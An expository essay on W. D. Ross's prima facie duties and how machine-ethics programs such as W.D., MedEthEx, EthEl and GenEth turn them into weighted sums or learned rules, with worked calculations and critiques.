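Many familiar duties are combinations of the basic ones. A lie, for example, injures the hearer and breaks the implicit promise to speak truthfully, so a calculation that added a separate duty not to lie would count the same fault twice. Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, includes only basic duties when he totals the case for and against an act, because these are almost always what Ross means by "prima facie duties".

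Researchers still use the list. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI models learn people's underlying values or only their surface preferences, draws on six of the seven duties and leaves out gratitude. It also compares the common goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in AI models to the duties of beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence.

### A promise against one extra unit of good

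Ross's main argument for a separate duty of fidelity is a numerical example. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good for that person, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, to whom I have promised nothing. The two acts have equally good effects otherwise. If the only duty is to produce the most good, I must break the promise. Ross thought that few people would accept this, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells the example with 100 and 101 units, which raises the advantage of breaking the promise from 0.1% to 1%.

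Ross did not believe that anyone could measure good this finely. He assumed only that good comes in definite amounts, which lets a philosopher suppose a figure for the sake of argument. He thought the conclusion also counted against hedonistic utilitarianism. Hedonists derive their principle from two claims: that producing the most good is what makes acts right, and that pleasure is the only good. If the first claim is false, producing the most pleasure cannot be what makes acts right either.

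Two variations use the same figures. In one, someone has promised a person a service worth 1,000 units, but a different service would give that person 1,001. Ross thought the promise should still outweigh so small a difference. In the other, there is no promise, but the person who would get 1,001 units is very bad and the person who would get 1,000 is very good. Ross thought justice outweighs the extra unit in this case.

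Utilitarians replied that the side effects of keeping and breaking a promise are never equal, because keeping promises strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking them weakens it. If keeping this promise adds 20 units of good through greater trust and breaking it destroys 30, keeping it produces 1,020 units and breaking it produces 971. Ross answered by raising the other person's benefit until it covers the damage. If that benefit is 1,051 units, breaking the promise produces 1,021 after the loss of trust, and the utilitarian must again break it for the sake of one unit. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. He thought the promise would still be binding, even though nobody else's trust is at stake.

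W. A. Pickard-Cambridge defended utilitarianism in 1932 with his own examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. In one, Chuck has promised to replace a string on Peter's violin, but Peter falls ill and will never play again. Chuck no longer seems to have a duty to replace it. Ross replied that both men had taken for granted that the promise would lapse if Peter could no longer play. A utilitarian can agree, and add that they took this for granted because replacing the string would do nobody any good.

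In Ross's last example, a man promises a dying friend that he will pass the friend's property on to a third person. Nobody else knows of the promise, and a fourth person could make better use of the property. Ross called it outrageous to give the property to the fourth person. Many people would agree, but his examples persuade only those who trust such judgements more than the theory. A utilitarian like Smart could reject the judgement. Even for someone who shares Ross's judgements, the example with 1,001 units shows only that a promise counts for more than one unit of good, not how much more.

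### What Ross held about weighing

Ross described the right act as the one, of all those open to the agent, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Olsen takes this to mean adding up the strengths of the duties in favour of an act and subtracting the strengths of the duties against it.

Ross suggests a different rule in another passage, where he tells the agent to study the situation until one duty seems more incumbent than any other, and then to do that one. Markosian sets out a rule of this kind in *Rossian Minimalism*, on which an act is right if it satisfies a duty and no alternative satisfies a more stringent one. Olsen gives a case where the two rules conflict. Suppose one act satisfies a single duty of strength 5, and the alternative satisfies two duties, of strengths 4 and 3. If strengths add up, the alternative is right, by 7 to 5, but if only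 the strongest duty counts, the first act is right. Olsen thinks the alternative is clearly right, and that Ross was a little sloppy in the passage that suggests otherwise.

Ross thought that non-maleficence is usually more binding than beneficence, and that fidelity, reparation and gratitude generally outweigh the duty to promote the general good. But he gave no complete ranking or numerical weights, and he wrote that he could see no general rules for estimating how stringent one duty is compared with another.

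He also denied that anyone could deduce the overall verdict from the duties. He thought it as self-evident as a mathematical axiom that keeping a promise is prima facie right, but that we can have only a probable opinion about whether keeping this promise today is right, all things considered. He compared this to judging a poem, whose overall beauty nobody works out from a list of its merits and defects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he borrowed a phrase from Aristotle for this, "the decision rests with perception".

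Ross accepted part of what a weighted sum requires. He thought that duties have strengths, which can differ, and that the right act has the best overall balance. He did not supply weights, and he doubted that there were rules for finding them. He also rejected the two positions that would make weights unnecessary. Immanuel Kant, as Ross understood him, held that no amount of good could justify breaking a promise, while Moore held that keeping a promise matters only for the good it does. A promise therefore has infinite weight for Kant, no weight of its own for Moore, and a finite weight for Ross, so that on Ross's view a great enough good can override a trivial promise.

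John Rawls complained that a theory like Ross's, with several principles and no account of how to weigh them, is "but half a conception". Anderson and colleagues worried that people could rationalise doing whatever they liked by declaring that the duty supporting it mattered most. They argued that without a decision procedure, Ross's theory could fail all four of their tests, starting with consistency, since an act may be right according to one duty and wrong according to another. The charge of inconsistency is a little unfair, because one prima facie duty can count for an act and another against it without contradiction, but the charge that his theory leaves people without an answer is stronger.

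### W.D., a program for Ross's theory

In 2004, the Andersons and Armen wrote W.D., a program that implements Ross's theory and is named after his initials. Their AAAI symposium paper, *Towards Machine Ethics: Implementing Two Action-Based Ethical Theories*, followed in 2005.

According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020), a survey of programs that apply ethical theories, W.D. did use weights. The user enters a value for how far each possible act satisfies or violates each duty, and the program picks the act with the highest weighted sum. As with JEREMY, the user has to turn the situation into numbers.

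*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) instead describes W.D. as relying on inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples. The survey is probably right about the 2004 program, since it describes the calculation specifically and classifies W.D. with JEREMY as an optimiser. By 2006 the team was using inductive logic programming in MedEthEx and had decided that linear weights were not expressive enough, so the 2020 paper may conflate the earlier and later work. Tolmeijer and colleagues also class W.D. as a hybrid of principles fixed in advance and bottom-up learning, which suggests that it could adjust its weights, but they do not explain how.

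Other programmers have built systems that use similar sums. The survey describes a health-care system by Pontier and Hoorn that gives separate weights to autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence. Van Dang and colleagues designed a household robot that scores each possible act under each of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and performs the act with the greatest overall utility. ETHAN, a system by Dennis and colleagues for civil aircraft, instead ranks its principles, putting avoiding harm to people first, then to animals, then to the aircraft itself, and then to other property. If such a ranking is strict, saving property never justifies injuring a person, whereas with finite weights it always does if enough property is at stake.

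### The weighted sum

The general calculation extends the formula for net pleasure:

Value of an act = Σ over duties [weight of the duty × Σ over persons (level of the duty for that person)]

A level is positive if the act satisfies the duty towards that person and negative if the act violates it. The right act is the one with the highest value.

This formula is a reconstruction of the sum that Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute to W.D., with the addition over persons written out. The Andersons and Armen kept this addition from utilitarianism when they moved to several duties. In their 2006 article, a duty's level combines its intensity, its duration and the number of people affected.

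The formula goes beyond Ross by assigning each kind of duty a weight that stays fixed across cases. On Olsen's reading of Ross, an agent can judge the strength of each duty anew in each case. With fixed weights, any difference between two promises has to be expressed in their levels. In *Foundations of Ethics*, Ross held that a promise to visit a sick friend binds more than a promise to go to the theatre with friends, and that explicit and recent promises bind more than casual and old ones. A program that gives every broken promise a level of −1 could not represent these differences.

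A promise could add a fixed amount to the case for keeping it, or an amount that depends on the promised benefit. If it always adds 50 units, only a rival benefit of more than 1,050 units justifies breaking a promise of a benefit worth 1,000, and only one of more than 60 justifies breaking a promise of a benefit worth 10. David Phillips, whose interpretation the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, thinks that fidelity works more like an intensifier, which strengthens the reason to give a certain good to a certain person. If it strengthens that reason by a tenth, the thresholds are 1,100 and 11 units. The weighted sum can represent either view, but on Phillips's view the fidelity level has to depend on the size of the promised benefit.

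### Net pleasure as a special case

Hedonistic act utilitarianism is one setting of this formula. Give beneficence and non-maleficence a weight of 1, and every other duty a weight of 0. For each person, let the beneficence level be the pleasure that the act is expected to bring, and let the non-maleficence level be the expected displeasure with a minus sign in front. The value of an act is then:

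1 × total expected pleasure + 1 × (−total expected displeasure) = net pleasure

A utilitarian and a follower of Ross can therefore use the same program and disagree only about what to enter. To calculate net pleasure with it, the user must measure benefits and harms only in pleasure, although Ross also counted virtue and intelligence. The user must also include the agent's own pleasure, while Ross defined beneficence as doing good to others.

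With equal weights, nobody needs to decide whether a loss is a harm or a missed benefit. In the version of the party without durations, the noise costs the neighbour 1 unit. The host could count this as a harm from the late party or as a benefit from stopping at ten. If the weights are equal and the promise is ignored, the late party leads by 0.1 either way. If harm has twice the weight of benefit, the late party loses by 0.9 when the noise counts as a harm, but still wins by 0.1 when the quiet counts as a benefit. Anyone who follows Ross in making non-maleficence the stricter duty therefore needs an account of what counts as harming someone, as well as a weight.

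### Why only the ratios matter

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every act's value by that number, so the acts stay in the same order. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 give the same verdicts as weights of 10, 20 and 30. Adding the same number to every weight can change the ratios between the weights, and so the order of the acts. Weights of 1 and 2 make one duty count twice as much as the other, but adding 8 to each gives 9 and 10, which are nearly equal.

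A convenient choice is to set the weight of beneficence at 1. Every other weight is then the number of units of benefit that one level of that duty is worth. This leaves six weights to choose with all seven duties, or four with Ross's shorter list of five.

*A Case of Value Pluralism*, a set of teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, points out that Ross gave no procedure and offers students a version of this one. For each act, the student scores every duty from 0, if the act goes against it, to 10, if the act fully satisfies it. Each duty has a percentage weight, for example 100% for non-maleficence and 90% for reparation. The student multiplies each score by the duty's weight, adds up the results for each act, and chooses an act with the highest total. The percentages need not add up to 100, because only their ratios matter. The lack of negative scores doesn't affect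 the ranking either, as long as the student scores every act on every duty, because shifting a duty's whole scale up adds the same amount to every act's total.

The ceiling at 10 causes more trouble. One question in the notes concerns a promise made to Jim on his deathbed to give his money to the Big-Eaters Club, when it could instead save 1,000 starving children. Suppose a student weights fidelity at 95% and beneficence at 70%, in line with the notes' claim that fidelity is the more important duty.

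| | Fidelity score | Beneficence score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the money to the club | 10 | 1 | 9.5 + 0.7 = 10.2 |
| Save the children | 0 | 10 | 0 + 7 = 7 |

The club gets the money, and would still get it if there were a million children, because beneficence cannot score above 10. Ross held that a very great good outweighs a comparatively trivial promise. To get that result, the student must either lower the fidelity score because the promise is trivial or use a scale with no upper limit.

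### The late party with a promise

The host can now include the promise to the neighbour in the calculation. As before, Act A lets the party run late and Act B ends it at ten. The pleasures of the host and the guest go under beneficence, and the neighbour's displeasure goes under non-maleficence. For fidelity, Act A scores −1 because it breaks the promise, and Act B scores +1 because it keeps it. The last column gives the duty differential, which is the level under A minus the level under B.

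| Duty | Weight | Act A | Act B | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | 1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Non-maleficence | n | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Fidelity | f | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The value of A is 2.4 − n − f, and the value of B is 1.3 + f. A is better when 2.4 − n − f is greater than 1.3 + f, or in other words when:

n + 2f < 1.1

If n + 2f is exactly 1.1, the acts tie. If it is greater, the host should stop at ten.

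With n at 1 and f at 0, the sum is the utilitarian one and A scores 0.1 higher, as it did in JEREMY. If n stays at 1, A remains better only while f is below 0.05, which makes keeping the promise instead of breaking it worth less than 0.1 units of pleasure. The smallest pleasure that JEREMY can record, a "somewhat pleasurable" effect that is "not very likely", is worth 0.2. A host who counts harm as much as benefit and still lets the party run late is therefore valuing the promise at less than half of that, a figure that few people who say promises matter would accept.

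If the host agrees with Ross that non-maleficence is stricter than beneficence, the late party is even harder to justify. Once n is above 1.1, A is wrong even if the host never made a promise. With n at 2 and f at 1, the late party is right only if it brings more than 4 extra units of benefit. Each further guest like the first adds 0.3, so it would take ten more to justify breaking the promise. This is the result Ross wanted, because only a large gain outweighs the promise.

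The 2 in the threshold comes from the scale, because the acts differ by two levels of fidelity. If the host scored keeping the promise as 0 instead of +1, the condition would be n + f < 1.1, and the same weight would have half the effect. So a fidelity weight of 0.5 has no definite meaning until someone defines one level of fidelity.

The threshold also depends on counting the host's own pleasure under beneficence. The late party gives the host 0.8 of the 1.1 extra units, but Ross's beneficence covers only other people. Olsen notes that Ross at first hesitated to recognise a duty to increase one's own pleasure, and later placed it under self-improvement. If that duty has weight s, the late party is better only when n + 2f is less than 0.3 + 0.8s, which is the original threshold when s is 1. If s is 0, the host's enjoyment gives no reason to keep the neighbour awake, and the threshold falls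 to 0.3.

The host can also use the threshold to work back from verdicts to weights. If the host is sure that breaking the promise for this party would be wrong, n + 2f must be more than 1.1. Suppose the host is equally sure that breaking the same promise would be right for a friend's farewell party, where staying late would bring ten times as much extra benefit and disturb the neighbour no more than before. Then n + 2f must be less than 11. These verdicts limit only the sum n + 2f, but a case without a promise would limit n alone. If the host may let the ordinary party run late when there is no promise, n must be below 1.1. Each new verdict either narrows the range of possible weights or conflicts with the earlier ones, in which case no set of weights fits them all.

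## Learning a rule from cases instead of fixing weights

In medicine, the Andersons and Armen found a set of verdicts that no weights can fit. They considered "linear weights", where each extra unit of a duty's level changes an act's value by the same amount, too inexpressive. They also did not want to assume in advance how duties are related. If one duty outweighs a second, and the second outweighs a third, the first may still not outweigh the third.

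So the team kept the levels, dropped the weights and had MedEthEx learn its rule, or decision principle, from ethicists' judgements about cases. They took the idea from John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting judgements about cases and general principles to fit each other. In the team's version, the ethicists' judgements stay fixed and only the principle changes.

### When a patient refuses treatment

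MedEthEx advises on only one kind of decision. When a competent adult (one able to make medical decisions) refuses a treatment that a health-care professional has recommended, the professional must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

The duties come from the four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: non-maleficence, beneficence, justice and respect for autonomy. Justice plays no part in this dilemma, which leaves three. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of external pressures, such as lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear. The team chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other applied fields.

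Each act gets a level from −2 to +2 on each duty:

| Level | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Probably prevents severe harm | Probably improves the patient's life significantly | Accepts a fully autonomous refusal |
| +1 | Probably prevents some harm | Probably improves it somewhat | Accepts a refusal that is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | Neither causes nor prevents harm | Neither act would improve it | – |
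| −1 | Probably leads to some preventable harm | The other act would have improved it somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Probably leads to severe preventable harm | The other act would have improved it significantly | – |

Autonomy is never scored 0 because the dilemma always involves it, and never −2 because neither act forces treatment on anyone. On the other two duties, the two acts get opposite scores. If accepting the refusal would lead to severe harm, it scores −2 and trying again scores +2. Harm and loss of benefit can each be none, some or severe, and there are two kinds of refusal, which makes 3 × 3 × 2, or 18 possible cases. The program asks questions about the patient and converts the answers into levels, so the user does not have to enter them directly.

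### Four cases that no weights fit

The team trained MedEthEx on four of the 18 cases. Its members took the right answers from their own ethicist and from the work of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had written a book on making decisions for others.

1. A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection, and will probably die without it. He has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. His decision is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it.
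2. A patient with a virus refuses a medicine that could only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept it.
3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he does not have cancer. The doctor should try again.
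4. A patient refuses safe, simple surgery to remove a very large growth from his face. It has damaged his career and social life, and the doctor thinks that depression explains the refusal. The doctor should try again.

Each duty differential below is the right act's level minus the wrong act's, so a positive number means that the duty favours the right act.

| Case | Right act | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
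|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. Virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. Facial growth | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Let n, b and a be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. A weighted sum picks the right act in a case only if the weighted differentials add up to more than zero. So the weights must satisfy four conditions:

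- Case 1: −4n − 4b + 3a > 0
- Case 2: −2b + 2a > 0
- Case 3: 2n + 2b − 2a > 0
- Case 4: 4b − 2a > 0

We can add twice the first line, twice the second, four times the third, and the fourth once. The coefficients of n then sum to −8 + 0 + 8 + 0 = 0, those of b to −8 − 4 + 8 + 4 = 0, and those of a to 6 + 4 − 8 − 2 = 0. If all four left-hand sides were positive, this sum would be positive too. It is zero whatever the weights are, so no weights satisfy all four conditions.

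Most of the conflict is between the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases. In the first case, autonomy must weigh more than 4/3 of the combined weight of the other two duties. In the third, it must weigh less than their combined weight. Both conditions can hold only if autonomy has a negative weight, so that respecting the patient's autonomy counts against an act. The virus and facial growth cases rule this out, since adding twice the second condition to the fourth gives 2a > 0, where a is the weight of autonomy.

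Anderson and Anderson wrote in *GenEth* (2014) that they had formally proved in 2006 that linear weights are insufficient. The version above is reconstructed from the levels they published for the four cases.

### How the program learns a rule

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming to look for rules that cover every true example of a relation and no false one. The relation is "the first act is ethically preferable to the second". The four training cases are true examples, and the team made four false ones by swapping the acts, which reverses the sign of every differential. The antibiotic case, for example, becomes (4, 4, −3), in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

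The program starts with the most general rule possible, under which every act is preferable to every other. This rule covers the four true examples but also the four false ones. The program then sets minimum values for the differentials and raises them until the rule no longer covers any false example. If this also excludes a true example, the program adds another clause to cover it. The result is a list of clauses, and the first act is preferable if it meets every condition in at least one of them.

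MedEthEx learned four clauses, one from each training case:

1. The autonomy differential is at least 3.
2. Non-maleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3, and autonomy at least −1.
3. Non-maleficence is at least 1, and autonomy at least −2.
4. Beneficence is at least 3, and autonomy at least −2.

Each of these minimums is one step above a value in a false example. The third clause has to cover the chemotherapy case, (2, 2, −2). Its minimum of 1 for non-maleficence excludes the virus case with its acts swapped, (0, 2, −2), and its minimum of −2 for autonomy excludes the swapped antibiotic case, (4, 4, −3). The clause needs no minimum for beneficence, because these two minimums exclude all four false examples.

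Under this rule, the professional should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to any harm or lose a significant benefit. Otherwise the professional should accept it. The professional would therefore accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and try again in the other seven.

### How much four cases can support

The team reported that the rule also gave the right answer in the other 14 cases. They had taken the right answers from Buchanan and Brock's discussion of similar cases, and assumed that bioethicists agree with them. The result is good evidence that the method can condense a set of judgements into a short rule, but weaker evidence that the rule is correct, because the team did not ask a separate group of ethicists to judge the 14 cases.

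The four training cases alone do not determine the rule, because none of them involves harm without a loss of benefit. The chemotherapy patient faces both harm and a loss of benefit, so his case fits "try again if there is any harm" and also "try again if there is some harm and some loss of benefit". MedEthEx produced the first rule because its learning method selects clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. An ethicist might not favor a rule for that reason.

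Anderson and colleagues thought the rule supported Ross's view that non-maleficence is the stricter duty, since any harm justifies another attempt, but a loss of benefit does so only if it is large. The support is indirect, because harm and benefit never conflict in these 18 cases. Each either favours trying again or is not at stake. In Ross's examples, an agent has to injure one person to help another.

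The rule also gives odd answers outside the refusal dilemma. Suppose one act scores 0 on non-maleficence, −1 on beneficence and +1 on autonomy, while another scores +1, +2 and +2. The first act is worse on every duty, but its differentials of −1, −3 and −1 satisfy the second clause, so it counts as preferable under the rule. This cannot happen in the refusal dilemma, where the autonomy differential is always ±2 or ±3. The team called part of the second clause "somewhat speculative" and planned to revise such clauses when a case contradicted them. But this verdict is clearly wrong without a new case, and the program could have excluded it from the start with a requirement that an act worse on every duty is never preferable.

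Even within the dilemma, the program relies on the user to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous. If the refusal might lead to severe harm, the program advises "accept" when the user judges it fully autonomous and "try again" otherwise. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that their approach gives a more satisfactory account of when to respect autonomy. They start from the reasons behind an act and derive ethical principles from the formal properties those reasons must have to be coherent. The Andersons' method instead takes a case-by-case judgement about autonomy as an input and learns what follows from it.

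### A different scale lets weights fit

The proof shows that no weights fit the four cases on the team's scale, but the scale is open to question. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 2 and accepting a doubtful one scores 1, but nothing in the definitions makes the first exactly twice as good as the second. The numbers could be just labels for "more" and "less". The calculations below, which the team did not report, use the published levels and change only this one score.

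If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores s and trying again still scores −1, the autonomy differential in the antibiotic case becomes s + 1, and the first condition becomes (s + 1)a > 4(n + b). The chemotherapy case still requires n + b > a. Together, these conditions require (s + 1)a > 4a. Because the weight a is positive, s must be greater than 3.

Any score above 3 is enough. With s at 4, weights of 0.5 for non-maleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy fit all four cases:

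| Case | Weighted differentials | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | −2 − 2.4 + 5 | 0.6 |
| Virus | 0 − 1.2 + 2 | 0.8 |
| Chemotherapy | 1 + 1.2 − 2 | 0.2 |
| Facial growth | 0 + 2.4 − 2 | 0.4 |

These weights and the learned rule give different answers in some cases. If a refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to some harm but no loss of benefit, the weighted sum favours accepting it, by 2 to 1, but the learned rule favours trying again. If the harm is severe, again with no loss of benefit, the sum is tied. Both methods fit the training cases perfectly, so those cases alone cannot show which method is right about other cases.

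To match the learned rule in all 18 cases, the weights have to meet stricter conditions. When the refusal is not fully autonomous, some harm must be enough on its own to justify trying again, so n must be greater than a. A significant benefit must also be enough on its own, but a smaller benefit must not be, so b must be between half of a and a. Since n is greater than a and b is greater than half of a, n + b is greater than 1.5a. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal must still be right when both severe harm and a significant benefit are at stake, so (s + 1)a must be greater than 4(n + b). It must therefore be greater than 6a, which means s must be greater than 5.

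With s at 6, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 fit all 18 cases. The hardest fully autonomous case is the antibiotic, where autonomy contributes 7 and the other duties contribute 4.4 + 2.4, or 6.8. When a refusal is not fully autonomous, some harm alone favours trying again by 2.2 to 2, and a significant benefit alone does by 2.4 to 2, but a smaller benefit alone falls short at 1.2 to 2. The other cases follow because adding harm or benefit only strengthens the case for trying again.

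Making the original scale less lopsided would not be enough to fit the cases. Trying again scores −1 whether or not the refusal is fully autonomous, although pressing a patient who has made a fully autonomous choice seems worse than pressing one who has been misled. If trying again after a fully autonomous refusal scored −2, the differential in the antibiotic case would rise from 3 to 4, but it must be greater than 4 to fit the training cases and greater than 6 to fit all 18.

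The Andersons and Armen were right that a weighted sum fails with the levels they chose. Those levels are equally spaced, but in the verdicts the step from a doubtful refusal to a fully autonomous one matters much more than the other steps. People who prefer weights can still use a sum if they give autonomy an uneven scale, so the failure does not show that the duties in this dilemma interact in a way that no sum can capture.

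The repaired sum and the learned rule would still give different answers if the team added a third level of harm, so that the non-maleficence differential could reach 6. In a case like the antibiotic's, the weighted sum would then favour trying again, by 9 to 7. The first clause of the learned rule would still favour accepting the refusal, because it depends only on autonomy. Whether to prefer the sum or the rule therefore depends partly on whether enough harm to a competent patient would justify trying again, which only the sum allows.

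### EthEl and the missed medicine

The team reused the learned rule in EthEl, an elder care system that decides when to remind a patient to take a medicine and, if the patient ignores the reminder, when to tell an overseer such as a doctor. The same three duties apply, and notifying the overseer takes the place of trying again. Unlike MedEthEx, which gives advice that a person can ignore, EthEl acts on its own conclusions.

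The overseer enters when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the most good the medicine could do and how long the patient would take to lose that benefit. EthEl raises and lowers the duty levels as the hours pass, and acts when the rule favours acting.

Suppose missing a dose would do severe harm after four hours, with the harm rising steadily over that time, and the autonomy differential is −2, as for a refusal that is not fully autonomous. After one hour, notifying the overseer scores +0.5 on non-maleficence and staying silent scores −0.5. The differential is 1, the minimum in the third clause, so EthEl notifies the overseer. If the medicine offered only a significant benefit, which the patient would lose over the same four hours, EthEl would wait three hours, until the differential reached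 3.

The example shows how a rule about one conversation can become a rule about timing. The transfer assumes that reporting a patient to an overseer is exactly as intrusive as asking the patient again, but some patients would mind the report far more.

The Andersons put a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, call it the first robot, as far as they know, to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. They also imagine a more capable EthEl in an assisted living home. It charges its batteries, visits residents, fetches a book and delivers reminders. Each time something changes, it ranks all its possible acts by the rule and does the best one. It has a duty to maintain itself as well as duties to the residents, so it can return to the charger when its battery is low if nothing more pressing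 comes up. The rule ranks everything the robot might do, whereas many safety rules only forbid certain acts.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, describe versions of the design in both a simulated robot and a real one.

### GenEth and the careful driver

MedEthEx began with three duties and a fixed scale. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, extended the method to also learn the duties and the relevant features of a dilemma through a dialogue with ethicists. The resulting program, GenEth, can start with no duties.

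An ethicist using GenEth describes a dilemma, enters a case, lists the features that matter and marks the better act. GenEth infers a duty to maximise any feature that is more present in the better act, and a duty to minimise any feature that is more present in the worse one. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program flags a contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes the cases or a finer range of degrees. This answers one of the worries about MedEthEx, because the ethicist can now refine the scale to fit the judgements.

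The Andersons illustrate GenEth with a car that can take control from its driver. They supply six cases, with differentials that again favour the right act. The last column, added here, gives the total under weights chosen to fit the cases: 2 for staying in lane and for preventing harm to people, and 1 for each other duty.

| Case | Right act | Avoiding collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm | Weighted total |
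|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Driver drifts in and out of lane on an empty road | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Driver brakes for a bale of hay with a car close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
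| Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no clear reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the first case, GenEth's rule mentioned only the driver's autonomy. The second case contradicted that rule, so the program tightened the rule's first clause and added one for staying in lane. The third case introduced speed and harm without changing the rule, and the fourth widened the scales for collision and harm. After all six cases, the rule had five clauses. An act is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, avoiding a collision, or preventing harm. It is also preferable if it keeps closer to the speed limit without allowing more harm. The last clause covers acts that are no worse on staying in lane, autonomy, speed or harm.

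Every weighted total in the table is positive, so a plain weighted sum fits these six cases too. They illustrate how GenEth works but give no reason to prefer a learned rule to weights.

The rule contradicts itself in a seventh case. Suppose the driver leaves the lane to avoid a person, and the car would hit that person if it took control to stay in lane. Taking control does better by 2 on staying in lane, and worse by 2 on both autonomy and harm. It satisfies the first clause, so the rule ranks it above leaving the driver in control. But leaving the driver in control does better on harm, which satisfies the third clause, so the rule also ranks that act above taking control. The weighted sum for taking control is 4 − 2 − 4 = −2, which favors leaving the driver in control.

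Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover every interaction between these duties, and that further cases would refine the rule. If someone entered the seventh case, GenEth would have to repair this fault. Until then, the rule cannot sort a robot's possible acts from best to worst, which is what Anderson and Anderson want a principle to do. A weighted sum always produces such an order, even when its weights are poor.

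They also chose inductive logic programming because it works with very few examples, which matters when ethicists must agree on each one. It can explain a verdict by identifying the clause that favoured an act and the cases behind that clause. They note that support vector machines, a statistical method that can handle relationships too complex for linear weights, give almost no explanation for their verdicts. They also tried decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, and found that the resulting rule covered fewer new cases and was harder to read. A weighted sum is easy to explain too, since it shows how much each duty contributed to the result, so the learned rule has a clear advantage in explanation only over the more opaque methods.

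### Testing GenEth against ethicists

The Andersons devised an "Ethical Turing Test" to evaluate GenEth's rules. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people can tell its answers from a human's. An earlier proposal for a moral version of his test compared a machine's conduct with ordinary human behaviour. The Andersons wanted a higher standard, so they compared the machine's answers with those of ethicists.

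The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: reminding patients about medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, which gave 140 answers. The ethicists agreed with GenEth's rules in 123, or about 88 per cent. On every question, a majority agreed with the rules, and on 17 all five did.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the rules on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed with the rules on three, three, four and seven questions, so together they agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent.

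About 60 per cent of the questions came from the cases used to train the rules. GenEth must reproduce the training verdicts, so the results on those questions show only whether other ethicists share those verdicts. This matters because the method depends on such agreement. The remaining 40 per cent, only about 11 questions, test whether the rules extend correctly to new cases. The overall figure combines both kinds of question. The Andersons also did not test a weighted sum on the same questions, so the result does not show that learned rules do better than weights.

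The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering a refused treatment, MedEthEx's original question. The Andersons suggest that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and they find the clearer agreement in the other three areas encouraging. But the cases that no weights fit also come from the refusal dilemma. The proof that no weights fit depends on the verdicts about the antibiotic and the chemotherapy being correct. Someone who thought that the doctor should ask the religious patient once more, or leave the cancer patient alone, could keep equal steps on the scale and find weights that fit.

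### From ethicists to the public

In *GenEth*, the journal version of the work, Anderson and Anderson (2018) still held that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide machines. They expected ethicists to agree more easily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. They thought machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree.

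In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the Andersons, Susan Anderson makes an exception for driverless cars. She had long thought that machines should not act on their own where lives are at stake, because even ethicists disagree about such decisions. She now argues that driverless cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and that people may accept them only if they have a say in how the cars behave when someone might die. She would settle those cases by the majority view in a society. She adds that people would still be making the decisions, because they would have given the cars their rules. In 2020 the Andersons, with Edmond Awad and Beishui Liao, had published a method for combining ethical principles with public opinion.

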